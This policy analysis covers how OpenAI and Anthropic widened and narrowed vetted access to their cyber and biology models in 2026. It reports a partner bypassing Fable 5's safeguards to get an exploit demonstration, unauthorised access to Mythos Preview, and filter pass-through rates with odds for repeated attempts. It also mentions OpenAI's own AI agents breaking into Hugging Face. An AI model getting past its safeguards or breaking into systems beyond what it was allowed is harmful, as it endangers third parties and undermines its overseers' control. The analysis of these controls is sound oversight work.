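In May OpenAI used a known flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites, to show how its three levels of access differed. When asked for a working exploit, the public version of GPT-5.5 refused, while the version for verified defenders wrote one and a vulnerable test server to run it on. When asked to run the exploit against a live website, the verified defenders' version declined, but GPT-5.5-Cyber built a tool to do it and tried the tool on the test server. The request named the website but included no evidence that its owner had agreed, so the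 main protection at that level was OpenAI's vetting of the user.

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) states that the company expected access to broaden as it got better at verifying identities, limiting customers to approved uses and monitoring for misuse. OpenAI did not say how much better it had to get. On 22 June, OpenAI updated GPT-5.5-Cyber and announced partnerships with organisations in seven more countries and the EU, according to Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026).

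### Altman's criticism and OpenAI's own limits

TechCrunch reported in April 2026 that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had criticised Anthropic for restricting access to its cyber model Mythos, and that OpenAI restricted a cyber model of its own soon afterwards. Fouad Matin, a cyber researcher at OpenAI, made a similar point to Altman's that month, telling reporters that "no one should be in the business of picking winners and losers".

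OpenAI was itself choosing who could use its most permissive models. It acknowledged this in April, when it wrote that such models needed "more restrictive deployments" than its ordinary ones. The companies differed mainly in what they restricted. Anthropic at first limited Mythos Preview to about 40 organisations, while OpenAI sold the underlying model to everyone and restricted only the version that refused less.

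This made OpenAI more dependent on its safeguards, because the public model was also good at hacking. In tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, GPT-5.5 completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company in two of ten attempts, and Mythos did so in three (Axios, *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders*, 2026).

Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) observed that selective access let OpenAI and Anthropic keep hacking tools from criminals while still making money from the tools, at a time when both companies were considering going public. Security firms were eager to get the models into their products, so a developer that refused them risked losing business to its rival, though admitting everyone risked a scandal.

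### What the August test measured

On 10 August OpenAI reorganised the programme, by then part of a product line named Daybreak, into Blue and Red tiers. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often each model completed requests for advanced cyber work. These included combining several flaws into one attack, getting past a login, and gaining more control over a computer than the user should have. The results were:

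- GPT-5.6 Sol with its public safeguards: 1.5%
- GPT-5.6 Sol with Blue access: 2.0%
- GPT-5.5-Cyber, the previous specialised model: 57.3%
- GPT-5.6-Cyber with Red access: 95.0%

Blue made almost no difference on this test because it removes only the outer filters that screen users' requests. GPT-5.6 Sol's own training still led it to refuse nearly all of the test's requests. OpenAI trained a different model to refuse less, and only Red customers could use it.

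OpenAI tested requests that were harder and riskier than code review, malware analysis and the other work Blue is for, so the results do not show that Blue access is worth little. In the React example from May, the lower tier could unlock a working exploit for a published flaw. The test also measured only whether a model would respond, not whether its answer would work.

GPT-5.6-Cyber, the model available to Red users, beat GPT-5.6 Sol at turning known flaws into exploits in one test, but did worse in another that rewarded finding flaws and writing good reports. Sol also did better on the hardest exploit test within the standard limit of 300 steps. Much of what OpenAI controlled through Red was therefore whether the model would help with dangerous work, rather than how skilled it was.

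The test suggests two reasons to vet Blue users carefully despite their very low completion rate. First, the outer filters no longer apply to Blue users, so they wouldn't stop one who found wording that got round the model's training. OpenAI would still monitor the account, but it might not act until after the model had helped. Second, the low rate was measured on GPT-5.6 Sol. If a later model had weaker refusals, the same approval could give much broader access.

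The change within the top level was large. Suppose an approved customer turns out to be malicious and sends 1,000 requests like those in the test. GPT-5.5-Cyber would answer about 573 and GPT-5.6-Cyber about 950. If the harm grows in proportion to the number answered, the loss *L* in the seller's cutoff rises by about two thirds. A seller who bears the whole loss and had accepted a 0.02% chance of misuse should then accept only 0.012%, and would need to check customers more strictly, unless defenders gain enough from the more permissive model to offset the added loss.

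OpenAI did require customers who already had GPT-5.5-Cyber to pass a new check before they could use Red, as it explained on its help page that month. They could keep the older model without the new approval, and in November OpenAI set 1 February 2027 as the date for removing that model from the API.

### Evidence for loosening in August

OpenAI said the higher completion rate was a response to researchers who had met "persistent refusals" from GPT-5.5-Cyber. The new model also benefited defenders. SpecterOps, a security firm and partner, reported that it had finished work in under a day that earlier models had not solved after weeks of occasional effort. OpenAI had also used it to find two previously unknown flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs web programs, and one of these findings led Google to make a fix.

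The evidence on risk came mainly from tests of the model. Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI rated GPT-5.6-Cyber's hacking ability as High, below the top level, Critical. The Next Web pointed out that this framework governs capability, not access. The rating does not measure how well OpenAI checks its customers. OpenAI gave no misuse rate for people who already had GPT-5.5-Cyber, and it left a fuller safety report for "a later date".

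OpenAI also granted the new access before some of the new safeguards were in place. It planned to introduce better monitoring in the weeks after the launch, and the hardware-key rule was to start on 1 September. The 1996 encryption rule had likewise loosened limits before the promised safeguard existed.

Vetting customers also does little to stop a model from acting in ways its user did not intend, a danger OpenAI itself mentioned. OpenAI was then investigating how its own AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, though it said GPT-5.6-Cyber was not involved. OpenAI strongly encouraged customers of Codex, its coding tool, to use a mode that reviews risky actions before the model takes them, but did not require it.

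In the August expansion, OpenAI also let companies such as Accenture, IBM, CrowdStrike, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks build the models into their own products and services, although ordinary Daybreak customers may not pass their access on to clients, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). A client of one of these companies might therefore benefit from a less-restricted model without applying to OpenAI. Whether this lowers the threshold for access depends on how carefully the company vets its clients and how directly those clients can steer the model.

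OpenAI clearly announced the August loosening and gave evidence that it helped defenders. But without figures on misuse or vetting errors, outsiders cannot tell whether the new safeguards offset the extra risk.

### Tighter logins and edited help pages

An attacker who would fail OpenAI's vetting can try to steal the account of someone who passed. OpenAI first responded with phishing-resistant login, which a fake website can't capture the way it can capture a password. From 1 June, individuals who used the most permissive models had to turn on a setting that required this kind of login. Organisations could instead attest that their own login systems offered the same protection.

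The later rule requires individuals to own a physical security key. A passkey saved on a phone or in a password manager does not count, because OpenAI wants one that cannot be copied from the device. Users who turn off the required security setting or no longer have a qualifying key on their account can lose Daybreak approval, and must verify their identity again to regain it. These rules make account theft less likely, but they do not help OpenAI identify customers who intend harm.

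OpenAI also gave individuals longer to comply. In August it set a deadline of 1 September, but its help page later gave 1 October for existing users. The page gives no reason for the extra month, though people may have needed time to buy keys and set them up.

By late November OpenAI no longer accepted applications for Red from individuals. The August announcement had described both tiers as available to "approved individuals and organizations", but OpenAI's later help page limits Red to approved businesses, with possible exceptions for some individuals. A freelance tester could still apply for Blue but would need a paid plan. Like the spending tiers described earlier, this requirement reveals little about what a customer intends to do.

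OpenAI also added a restriction within the Red tier. Organisations approved for the tier are eligible for GPT-5.6-Cyber, but they need separate approval for the newer GPT-6 Cyber and can use it only from network addresses they have registered. This follows the principle that access should narrow as models become more capable.

Other edits made access easier. In June, OpenAI required companies that wanted Trusted Access to reserve a whole account or workspace for internal security work. By November, a company could use an account that also served its customers, as long as it turned Daybreak on only for internal projects. OpenAI had in the meantime added switches for individual projects, which served as a replacement safeguard.

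OpenAI also changed who can get fewer refusals from Astra, a model whose release it had delayed in August because of its hacking abilities. At first, only Red users could. A newer version of OpenAI's help page extends this to Blue users whose workplace has passed the stricter Red review, including employees whose administrator has granted them only Blue. Other Blue users still get the standard safeguards.

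OpenAI announced the main steps in dated posts, but many of these smaller rules appeared on help pages that show only how long ago they were last edited. OpenAI may also have emailed customers. Saved copies of the pages can show that a rule changed, but often not whether OpenAI published the new wording before or after it started applying the rule. Some of the edits tightened access, which suggests that OpenAI was not using these pages only to hide loosening.

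### The August verification error

On 19 August 2026, individual users began reporting on OpenAI's forum that their Blue access had disappeared. OpenAI said on its help page that it had fixed a technical fault in how it verified people and had withdrawn Blue access from the individual accounts involved. It called this its own error and apologised. Users who received an email could reapply under "current eligibility requirements", with no guarantee of approval.

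OpenAI's reply on the forum was vaguer. It said that because of a technical issue, "a limited set of users" no longer had active access and would need to verify again. The help page fits better with a fault that had wrongly approved people, whose access OpenAI removed after fixing the check, although the reply alone could also describe a fault that had wiped out valid approvals. Wrongful approvals would also explain why OpenAI asked for new applications instead of restoring the old approvals. But OpenAI did not say outright that anyone ineligible had gained access.

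Users' posts in the forum thread *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account* add details that OpenAI has not confirmed. One person reported passing verification on 11 August and losing access on 19 August. Another said they had access for only one day. Several said they had received no warning. Some who followed the link in OpenAI's email reported that they could not start a new check, and one said they failed three times before the site blocked further attempts.

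One user said the contractor's identity check succeeded but that OpenAI still marked the attempt as failed. Another posted an apparent status message from OpenAI's system that listed the account as eligible after it had lost access. These reports might reflect a second fault in the reapplication process, or a check that covers more than a person's identity document.

According to its August help page, OpenAI did not allow retries or appeals after a failed verification. By November, users could try again if the system offered another attempt. Support staff still could not overturn a result or explain the checks behind it, so a legitimate user who failed could not find out why.

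The error roughly reproduced the test suggested earlier, in which the same application is submitted on two dates. Some users passed the first check and failed the second within weeks, apparently without any change in their circumstances. This suggests that the threshold applied in practice had changed, although a thread of complaints is not enough to establish how often the results differed.

Neither of OpenAI's statements says how many accounts were affected, when the fault began, what the system got wrong or whether any of the affected users had misused their access. It is also unclear how many people regained access and whether the "current" requirements were stricter than the earlier ones. In the thread *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue*, a user reported having had access for more than a month, which suggests that some affected approvals predated the Blue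 tier.

If the fault let in people who should have failed, OpenAI had been applying a lower standard than its written one, without anyone deciding to lower it. Outsiders learned of the problem only when OpenAI corrected it. If the fault instead erased valid approvals, the correction tightened access for people who had done nothing wrong. In either case, OpenAI put its current criteria ahead of keeping existing customers, which is some evidence against commercial pressure in this instance.

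### GPT-Rosalind beyond the United States

GPT-Rosalind is a series of OpenAI models for biology and drug discovery. When OpenAI launched it on 16 April 2026, only approved enterprise customers in the United States could use it. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) sets out three criteria: the organisation must do legitimate research that clearly benefits the public, have controls against misuse, and restrict the model to approved users in a secure environment.

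OpenAI's application form, *Request access*, made these criteria more concrete. An applicant organisation needed a way for staff to report misconduct, protection against insiders who might misuse the model, and a named person responsible for safety. The person who submitted the form then had to show a government ID and give basic information about the organisation.

OpenAI widened access in several steps:

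- In May it extended the model to selected US government and allied partners working on public health and biodefence, as OpenAI announced.
- In June it opened applications to eligible organisations worldwide. It also offered a workspace that it would manage for qualified organisations without an Enterprise account.
- On 11 September it ended the research preview, and it set published prices to take effect on 5 October.

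Vetting matters even more in the life-science programme than in the cyber programme. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026), published on 3 June, describes a model trained to answer sophisticated biology questions that GPT-5.5 might refuse, but still supposed to refuse malicious requests that would meaningfully help someone make a biological weapon. OpenAI used automatic filters to block unsafe answers in real time on its main models, but not on this one. It called trusted access the "primary safeguard" and relied on monitoring to detect misuse afterwards.

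A Blue customer in the cyber programme gets a model that still refuses most advanced attack requests, while a GPT-Rosalind customer gets one that refuses less and has no real-time filter. If OpenAI wrongly approves a dangerous applicant, the remaining protections are the model's refusal of clearly malicious requests, the customer's internal controls and OpenAI's chance of noticing misuse later.

OpenAI published the system card as it widened access, so outsiders could see some of the evidence when the change took effect. OpenAI rated the model High for biological and chemical risk, but below Critical. The new model matched or beat GPT-5.5 on five of six risk-related tests; the exception was a test on problems in virus experiments. Its score for designing DNA sequences that bind to certain proteins was well below the level that would concern OpenAI. An internal safety group approved the plan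 for safeguards.

OpenAI's June announcement, *Introducing new capabilities to GPT‑Rosalind*, also gives evidence of benefits. On a test of practical laboratory work, the model scored 63.2%, compared with 55.8% for GPT-5.5. The gains were smaller in medicinal chemistry, at 27.5% against 25.1%, and in genomics, at 21.6% against 20.4%. These scores suggest that legitimate researchers would gain something from the model, but don't measure how much of that gain would come from fewer refusals.

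Most of this evidence was about the model, whereas the June decision was about who could use it. The most relevant evidence would have been how many applicants OpenAI had refused in the first seven weeks, how many customers had broken the rules, and whether customers' security matched what they had promised. The system card reports none of this. It mentions business verification and compliance screening, but not whether these worked as well for a laboratory in Brazil or India as for one in Boston.

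OpenAI still had a reasonable case for dropping the country limit. A drug company in Denmark is not obviously more dangerous than one in the United States, and researchers abroad could use the model to develop treatments. OpenAI had also said in April that it would limit the launch to US customers "to start", so the expansion was no surprise. OpenAI kept its three main criteria when it dropped the limit.

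Revenue may have influenced the timing. OpenAI announced the global expansion alongside its work with Novo Nordisk, a Danish drug maker it could not have served under the US-only rule. It began charging published prices four months later. But OpenAI might have taken the same steps to help more scientists, and no public record shows how it weighed the two motives.

Academics later got a separate way to apply. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* refers to applications through its Academic Plan, which researchers track separately from ordinary institutional requests. An owner or administrator of an approved organisation must accept the terms, acknowledge the price and authorise activation before anyone there can use the model. The June system card describes separate checks for government and non-government applicants but does not separately assess the risks or safeguards for academics.

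OpenAI also offers a lower biology tier for organisations that want to use its main models. The terms in OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* require customers to name someone to oversee access and to report suspected misuse within 24 hours. OpenAI can change the terms by posting an update on the application form's web page, and changes normally take effect immediately. Approved customers have little reason to revisit that page, so OpenAI could change the terms without many of them noticing.

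## Anthropic's restricted cyber models, 2026

Anthropic's eligibility criteria were initially much narrower than OpenAI's. In April 2026, only about 50 organisations could use its strongest cyber model, Claude Mythos Preview. By October, an individual bug hunter with a passport and a paid subscription could apply to use a newer version. Anthropic announced the main steps in between, and had usually said in advance what would have to happen before it took them.

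### From 50 organisations to 200

Project Glasswing began on 7 April with eleven named partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and over 40 other organisations. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), these other organisations all built or maintained critical software.

Anthropic did not plan to release Mythos Preview to the public. It hoped to release other "Mythos-class" models, meaning similarly capable ones, once it had safeguards to detect and block their most dangerous outputs. It did not set a standard the safeguards had to meet, such as a share of harmful requests to block. It wanted to try the safeguards on a weaker model first, and did so the following week with Claude Opus 4.7, as The Stack reported. Security professionals could apply to the first version of the Cyber Verification Program if the new filters blocked their work. Also in April,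 some people outside Glasswing gained unauthorised access to Mythos Preview, even though it was restricted to a short list of users.

On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people. Each had to meet security requirements before getting access. Anthropic had said in May that it would add partners. Membership roughly quadrupled, but nothing in the published criteria suggests that the eligibility threshold fell.

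Anthropic also had evidence that the model helped. On 22 May, Anthropic reported that it and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Reviewers, mostly from independent security firms, checked 1,752 findings that the model had rated serious in a separate scan of open-source software. They confirmed 1,587 as real flaws, 1,094 of them serious.

### Fable 5 and the missing safeguards

Anthropic set a stricter condition for releasing Mythos-class models to everyone. On 22 May it wrote that it would do so once it had developed "far stronger" safeguards, and that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent their misuse. On 2 June it repeated that nobody had yet developed the safeguards it needed, and CyberScoop reported that Anthropic would not release the models to the public for that reason.

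A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released one of these models, Claude Fable 5, to the public. Nolan (2026) called this a considerable step for a company that had at first judged such models too dangerous to release.

Fable 5 was the same model as Mythos 5 but with extra filters, and Glasswing partners received Mythos 5 at the same time. For some requests about cybersecurity or biology, Claude answered with an older model, Opus 4.8, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Dianne Penn, a product manager at Anthropic, told Axios that the company was being deliberately conservative, so the filters would also catch some legitimate security work.

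This may explain how Anthropic could release Fable 5 so soon. In its 2 June post, Anthropic described the difficulty as making safeguards both strong and precise. A filter that blocks most security work can be strong without being precise, because it doesn't have to distinguish defenders from attackers. The condition in that post also concerned "Mythos-level capabilities", and Fable 5 withheld the riskiest cyber ones, so on that reading Anthropic kept its word. The May condition is harder to reconcile with the release because it covered all Mythos-class models, including Fable 5.

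Later test results suggest that the filters work. In *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*, Todd describes results that Anthropic published in October for CyScenarioBench, a test of multi-stage cyberattacks. The filters on Anthropic's generally available model stopped every attempt at the first prompt. The release of Fable 5 therefore made the model public while still restricting one kind of help.

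### Finished results instead of direct access

A US export-control order kept both models offline for part of June. On 21 August, Anthropic widened access in another way by letting customers on its Enterprise plan use Mythos 5 without joining Glasswing, but only through Claude Security, a tool that scans a company's code for flaws. The tool lists each flaw's type and severity and suggests a fix. Customers cannot use it to give Mythos 5 other instructions, and a person must approve every patch.

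Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that giving someone only a patch or a security alert is less risky than giving them direct access to the model, because a person with direct access has much more control and can try to steer the model towards harm.

In Landolt and colleagues' illustrative estimates, an attacker would need about 7 weeks to reach a working exploit with Mythos Preview and nearly 12 with Opus 4.6. An attacker who got the flaw from a Mythos scan but wrote the exploit with Opus 4.6 would need just over 10 weeks (1/0.31 + 1/0.14).

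The scan saves the attacker about 1.3 weeks, while direct access saves about 4.6. A seller could reasonably run lighter checks on scan customers, who get less than a third of the benefit. But this calculation leaves out flaws that the older model would never find, and a scan that finds them could be worth far more to an attacker.

The argument also depends on whose code the customer scans. Anthropic describes Claude Security as a tool for code the customer owns, but did not explain in its announcement how it checks ownership. Anyone can copy open-source code, and a list of its unpatched flaws is useful to attackers as well as maintainers. So the restriction on outputs justifies checking the customer's profession and past work less strictly, but makes it more important to check the customer's right to scan the code.

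Anthropic also began helping partners build Mythos 5 into their security products. The partners' customers would receive a specific result, such as a set of patches, without ever prompting the model. This arrangement shifts vetting from the customer to the product, and someone has to confirm that users can't steer the model indirectly, for instance through the files they submit. Anthropic said that it and its partners had measures to keep the model within its intended task, but gave no test results.

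### Three tiers in October

On 6 October Anthropic merged Glasswing and the Cyber Verification Program into three tiers: Defense, Red Team and Specialized Access. According to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), every tier includes the company's most capable models, among them Mythos 5.1. Anthropic had previously limited Mythos 5.1 to a small set of vetted organisations.

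Anthropic had signalled the change months earlier. In June it wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. In August it said that approved customers would first get broader help from its Opus and Sonnet models, and later get access to Mythos-class models. In October it announced both together. But its condition had become vaguer. Anthropic had said that much stronger safeguards must exist before a general release, whereas for the tiers it promised only to reach as many defenders as it safely could.

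The October change tightened access for some customers. In early September, when the programme still had a single level, a customer published Anthropic's approval email, *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026). One approval then unblocked basic penetration testing, red teaming (simulated attacks) and bug-bounty work. From October, new applicants needed Red Team Access for penetration testing, and freelancers were not eligible for it. They could now apply to use a stronger model, but only for defensive work such as analysing malware or confirming that a flaw is real.

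On CyScenarioBench, the filters blocked 46 of 50 attempts at a multi-stage attack by a user with Defense Access. If that rate is typical, about 8% of attempts get past the filters, and a user who made ten independent attempts would have a 57% chance of getting past them at least once. An attempt that gets past the filters can still fail, and nine blocked attempts should alert whoever monitors the account.

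With Red Team Access, the filters blocked none of the 50 attempts, and the model completed 34, the same success rate as with no safeguards. Anthropic still blocks some actions in this tier, such as deploying ransomware. But for attacks like those in the test, the remaining safeguards are vetting, monitoring and the security of customers' accounts.

Existing Glasswing members moved into the highest tier, Specialized Access, without new approval for current models, an exception that Anthropic announced. Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026) reports that new applicants for this tier must be authorised to test safety-critical systems. Anthropic had chosen Glasswing members mainly because attacks on their software would do great damage, so some of them might not have qualified as new applicants. OpenAI, by contrast, required existing users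 of its specialised cyber model to pass a new check before using the next one.

### Three versions of the help page

Anthropic publishes the detailed criteria on a help page. In July the page was called *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* and covered the single-level programme. The table compares the July version with copies from late October and early December.

| | July | October | December | Direction and notice |
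|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Opus and Sonnet | Mythos 5.1 added | Mythos 5.2 added | Looser, announced |
| Who may apply | Users with a legitimate defensive purpose | Organisations, plus individuals on paid plans for Defense Access | Same | Looser for Mythos, tighter for penetration testing, announced |
| Evidence | A description of the intended use | Identity details, a description of the work and attested security controls | Detailed list of proof for Red Team Access | Tighter, new tier requirements announced, December list apparently only on the page |
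| Approved users | No cap listed | Administrators assign seats | No default cap for Defense, 75 for Red Team, 25 for Specialized | Tighter, apparently only on the page |
| Data retention | Required | Not required for customers already exempt on Fable or Mythos | Exemption limited to internal use | Looser, then slightly tighter, apparently only on the page |
| Work for clients | Some platforms take part, others can register interest | Applications open for services run by the customer's own staff | Applications also open for some defensive products | Looser, apparently only on the page |
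| Login security | No rule listed | Multi-factor login, with a stricter rule for Defense Access from 15 December | Same deadline | Tighter, about ten weeks' notice |
| Target for a decision | Two business days | Seven business days | Two days for Defense, two weeks for Red Team | Neutral, apparently only on the page |

Most of the loosening lets in new users and new kinds of work. The tightening can only partly offset this, because most of it protects approved accounts or limits how many people can use them. Stronger logins, like OpenAI's, don't screen out approved customers who intend harm.

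The retention exemption matters because stored data lets Anthropic look for misuse. In July, a customer that normally kept no data had to create a separate workspace with storage turned on. By October, customers with an exemption for Fable or Mythos could use the whole programme without storing data. Anthropic had presumably examined these customers when it granted the exemption, but it did not publish its reasons. By December, it had limited the exemption to internal use. It had also started accepting defensive products, but only if they retained data and their users couldn't direct the model or see its raw output.

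In early December the notice at the top of the page still read "Updated October 6, 2026", although Anthropic had since edited the page to cover Mythos 5.2, which it released in November. The date may refer to the programme's relaunch, but a customer could easily assume the page had not changed since.

In October the page also listed reasons why Anthropic might refuse an organisation. They included the risk that someone could compel access or divert the capability to another use, and Anthropic said it was more cautious with organisations that mainly served military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. By December Anthropic had removed the list. An outsider can't tell from the page whether reviewers still apply the same standards or Anthropic has relaxed them. OpenAI similarly deleted "military and warfare" from its usage policy, although that deletion removed a rule rather than an explanation.

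The requirements for individual researchers are also unclear. Claims Journal and Todd both reported in October that researchers needed a record of reported vulnerabilities. Anthropic's help page did not list such a record among the things an individual had to provide in October or December. In December, Anthropic asked for a government photo ID, possibly a live selfie, and a description of the applicant's security work. If reviewers don't ask for a record, the threshold for individuals is mostly an identity check.

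### The case for widening and the commercial facts

Anthropic mainly argues that defenders need time before similar models spread. On 2 June it predicted that many other AI companies would have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months and might release them without adequate safeguards. This is a foreign-availability argument based on a forecast. The forecast is plausible because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had already come close to Mythos in the UK test of simulated attacks on a company.

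The benefit of wider access depends on who gets it, because flaws now take longer to fix than to find. By 22 May, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported, and some had asked it to slow down. Many of the reports were recent, but the backlog persisted. Todd cites Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, who later found that Anthropic's public ledger marked only 202 of the 26,153 findings it had reported as fixed. By contrast, companies using Claude Security with the weaker Opus 4.7 patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, largely because they were fixing their own code. The evidence for admitting organisations that can fix what they find is therefore stronger than the evidence for admitting more bug hunters, who may only add to the backlog.

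Anthropic's second argument was that its safeguards had improved. The October tests support this for the public models and, to a lesser extent, for Defense Access. They don't measure how well Anthropic vets its customers, which matters most for Red Team Access. Anthropic did not argue that the danger had passed, and two days after launching the tiers it wrote that Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber risk enough (Anthropic, 2026).

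A clean record among the early users would not be conclusive either. In a September report on misuse, Anthropic (2026) described cases from December 2025 to August 2026, all involving Haiku, Sonnet or Opus models. Even if none of the roughly 200 organisations with direct access to Mythos had misused it, the true misuse rate could still be as high as 1.5%, by the rule of thumb given earlier. These organisations were also hand-picked, so their behaviour is weak evidence of how the larger group that could apply from October would behave.

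Anthropic also had commercial reasons to widen access. It promised participants up to $100 million in free usage during the research preview. After that, they would pay $25 per million input tokens (word fragments) and $125 per million output tokens. Fable 5 cost 60% less, at $10 and $50 according to *Behold Mythos!*, but its market was far larger. Anthropic does not charge extra for Mythos scans in Claude Security, but customers pay for the tokens they use.

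Competition and the stock market may also have influenced Anthropic's decisions. OpenAI started its own programme for verified defenders in February and expanded it on 10 August, eleven days before Anthropic announced that it would widen the Cyber Verification Program. A company preparing to sell shares has a reason to show that it can sell its best products widely. Anthropic sold shares to the public on 19 November, about six weeks after it introduced the three tiers, in what the Associated Press called the biggest offering ever.

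None of this proves that revenue or the share offering caused the widening. In April Anthropic stated its goal of wider access, and in June its plan to scale up the programme, both before OpenAI's August expansion. A share offering can also make a company more cautious, because a cyberattack by an approved customer could hurt the share price. But Anthropic's stated aim of helping defenders does not prove that it set each threshold at the right level. As with OpenAI's programmes, outsiders would need figures on refusals and misuse to judge that.

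### Choosing winners among security firms

Anthropic also faced the opposite criticism, that selective access lets AI companies choose winners among security firms. In June 2026 Axios called Anthropic and OpenAI cybersecurity's new "kingmakers". It argued that security firms had competed mainly on talent, data and infrastructure for decades, and now also needed access to the right models. Organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview.

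The original partners included Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which all sell security products. In August Anthropic was working with partners to build Mythos 5 into security products, while other firms could only register their interest. In late October it still wasn't reviewing product applications from firms in the Cyber Verification Program. This gave the partners at least two months' head start on development, though Anthropic may have wanted to try the arrangement with a few companies it knew.

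Companies could use acceptance into even the less exclusive programme as advertising. TechIntelPro's *MIND Joins Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program as First DLP Firm* (2026) carries a press release in which MIND, a data-security company, calls its acceptance in May a "distinction". Anthropic had approved MIND for fewer interruptions on dual-use work, but a customer might take the approval as an endorsement of MIND's products.

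Anthropic reduced one of the partners' advantages by relaxing their confidentiality terms. According to teiss, a spokesperson said that partners had originally asked for the protections and that Anthropic had since adapted them. Partners could now share what they learned with other companies, regulators, open-source maintainers and the public, as long as they did so responsibly. Such sharing helps firms without access protect themselves, but not build a competing product.

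Anthropic went further in December by opening product applications. This shows a difficulty with the complaint, because admitting more firms makes the market fairer but also gives more people a route to the model. Anthropic could make its choices fairer without lowering the threshold by publishing objective criteria and applying them to everyone. The December list of evidence for Red Team Access is a step in that direction, since a small testing firm can now see what it needs. But meeting the listed requirements does not guarantee approval, and now that Anthropic has removed its reasons for refusal from the page, a rejected firm will find it harder to work out why a competitor got in.

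## Governments and disclosure laws enter the decision, 2025–2026

Until June 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI largely decided for themselves who could use their models. That month the US government barred foreigners from two Anthropic models and limited the first customers for an OpenAI model. By August it had finished a voluntary process for reviewing new models before release. California had meanwhile begun requiring large developers to publish their safety policies and explain changes to them. Such laws might expose an unannounced change in eligibility criteria, but they cover less than one might expect.

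### A nationality test Anthropic could not apply

At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, three days after releasing Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic received a letter from the US government ordering it to suspend access to both models for every foreign national. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off all users. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the security concern.

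Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, called this the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model. The government had not published its legal basis, but Rozenshtein thought the Commerce Department had probably sent an "is informed" letter, which can immediately require one company to get a licence, without public consultation. US law already treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export. It is much less clear whether letting someone use a model on a company's own servers counts as one. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to cover such remote access.

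David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said that a trusted partner had bypassed Fable's safeguards in a way that made a cyber weapon usable, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. But Anthropic said the technique had exposed only a few minor, already known flaws.

Amazon researchers had written the report that prompted the order, and in one case they had got Fable to demonstrate how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic then tested other models on the flaws in the report. According to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), every model it tested could produce the same demonstration, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. This is a foreign-availability argument backed by a direct test, but Anthropic ran the test itself and covered only the flaws in Amazon's report, so the test couldn't show what else the technique might unlock.

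Anthropic also trained a new classifier, which blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but interrupted harmless coding work more often. According to Anthropic, government researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong. On 26 June the government approved Mythos 5 for some US organisations, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes a letter in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that a licence was "no longer required". Anthropic restored access on 1 July.

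The new classifier gave the government a reason to loosen the restriction, at least for the technique in the report. But the government published no standard that Anthropic had failed on 12 June and met on 30 June. Only Anthropic faced controls, although OpenAI's June update of GPT-5.5-Cyber scored 85.6% on a test of reproducing known flaws, against 83.8% for Mythos 5. Axios could not establish why the government treated the companies differently. Both models were restricted to selected customers, so wider public access doesn't explain it. The reported bypass, however, concerned Fable, which shared its underlying model with Mythos.

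The government was also under some commercial pressure. Rozenshtein wrote that it wanted a quick settlement because a long ban could shake confidence in the whole US AI industry. In return for a smoother process, Anthropic offered the government earlier access to models, staff to help its evaluators and computing power for testing. Bove (2026) described the result as a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

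### Twenty customers for GPT-5.6

In late June two White House offices asked OpenAI to release its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of partners at first. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that this was the first time the government had asked a US company to restrict a model before launch. A source told Axios that the offices made the request because of the model's "Mythos-like" capability and that OpenAI had been discussing the release with officials since before the Anthropic order.

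OpenAI launched the model on 26 June for about 20 companies. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the government had approved each company's participation. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) used softer wording, saying the company had "shared" the partners' participation with the government. If officials could refuse a company, they were setting an eligibility threshold, but if they only received a list, OpenAI was still choosing its own customers. Neither OpenAI nor the government published the criteria.

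OpenAI complied with the arrangement but objected to it, writing that such a process should not become the long-term default because it kept the best tools from defenders and other users. The restriction did not last long. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an August article from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning policy institute, cites an 8 July Axios report that the administration had cleared a broad launch.

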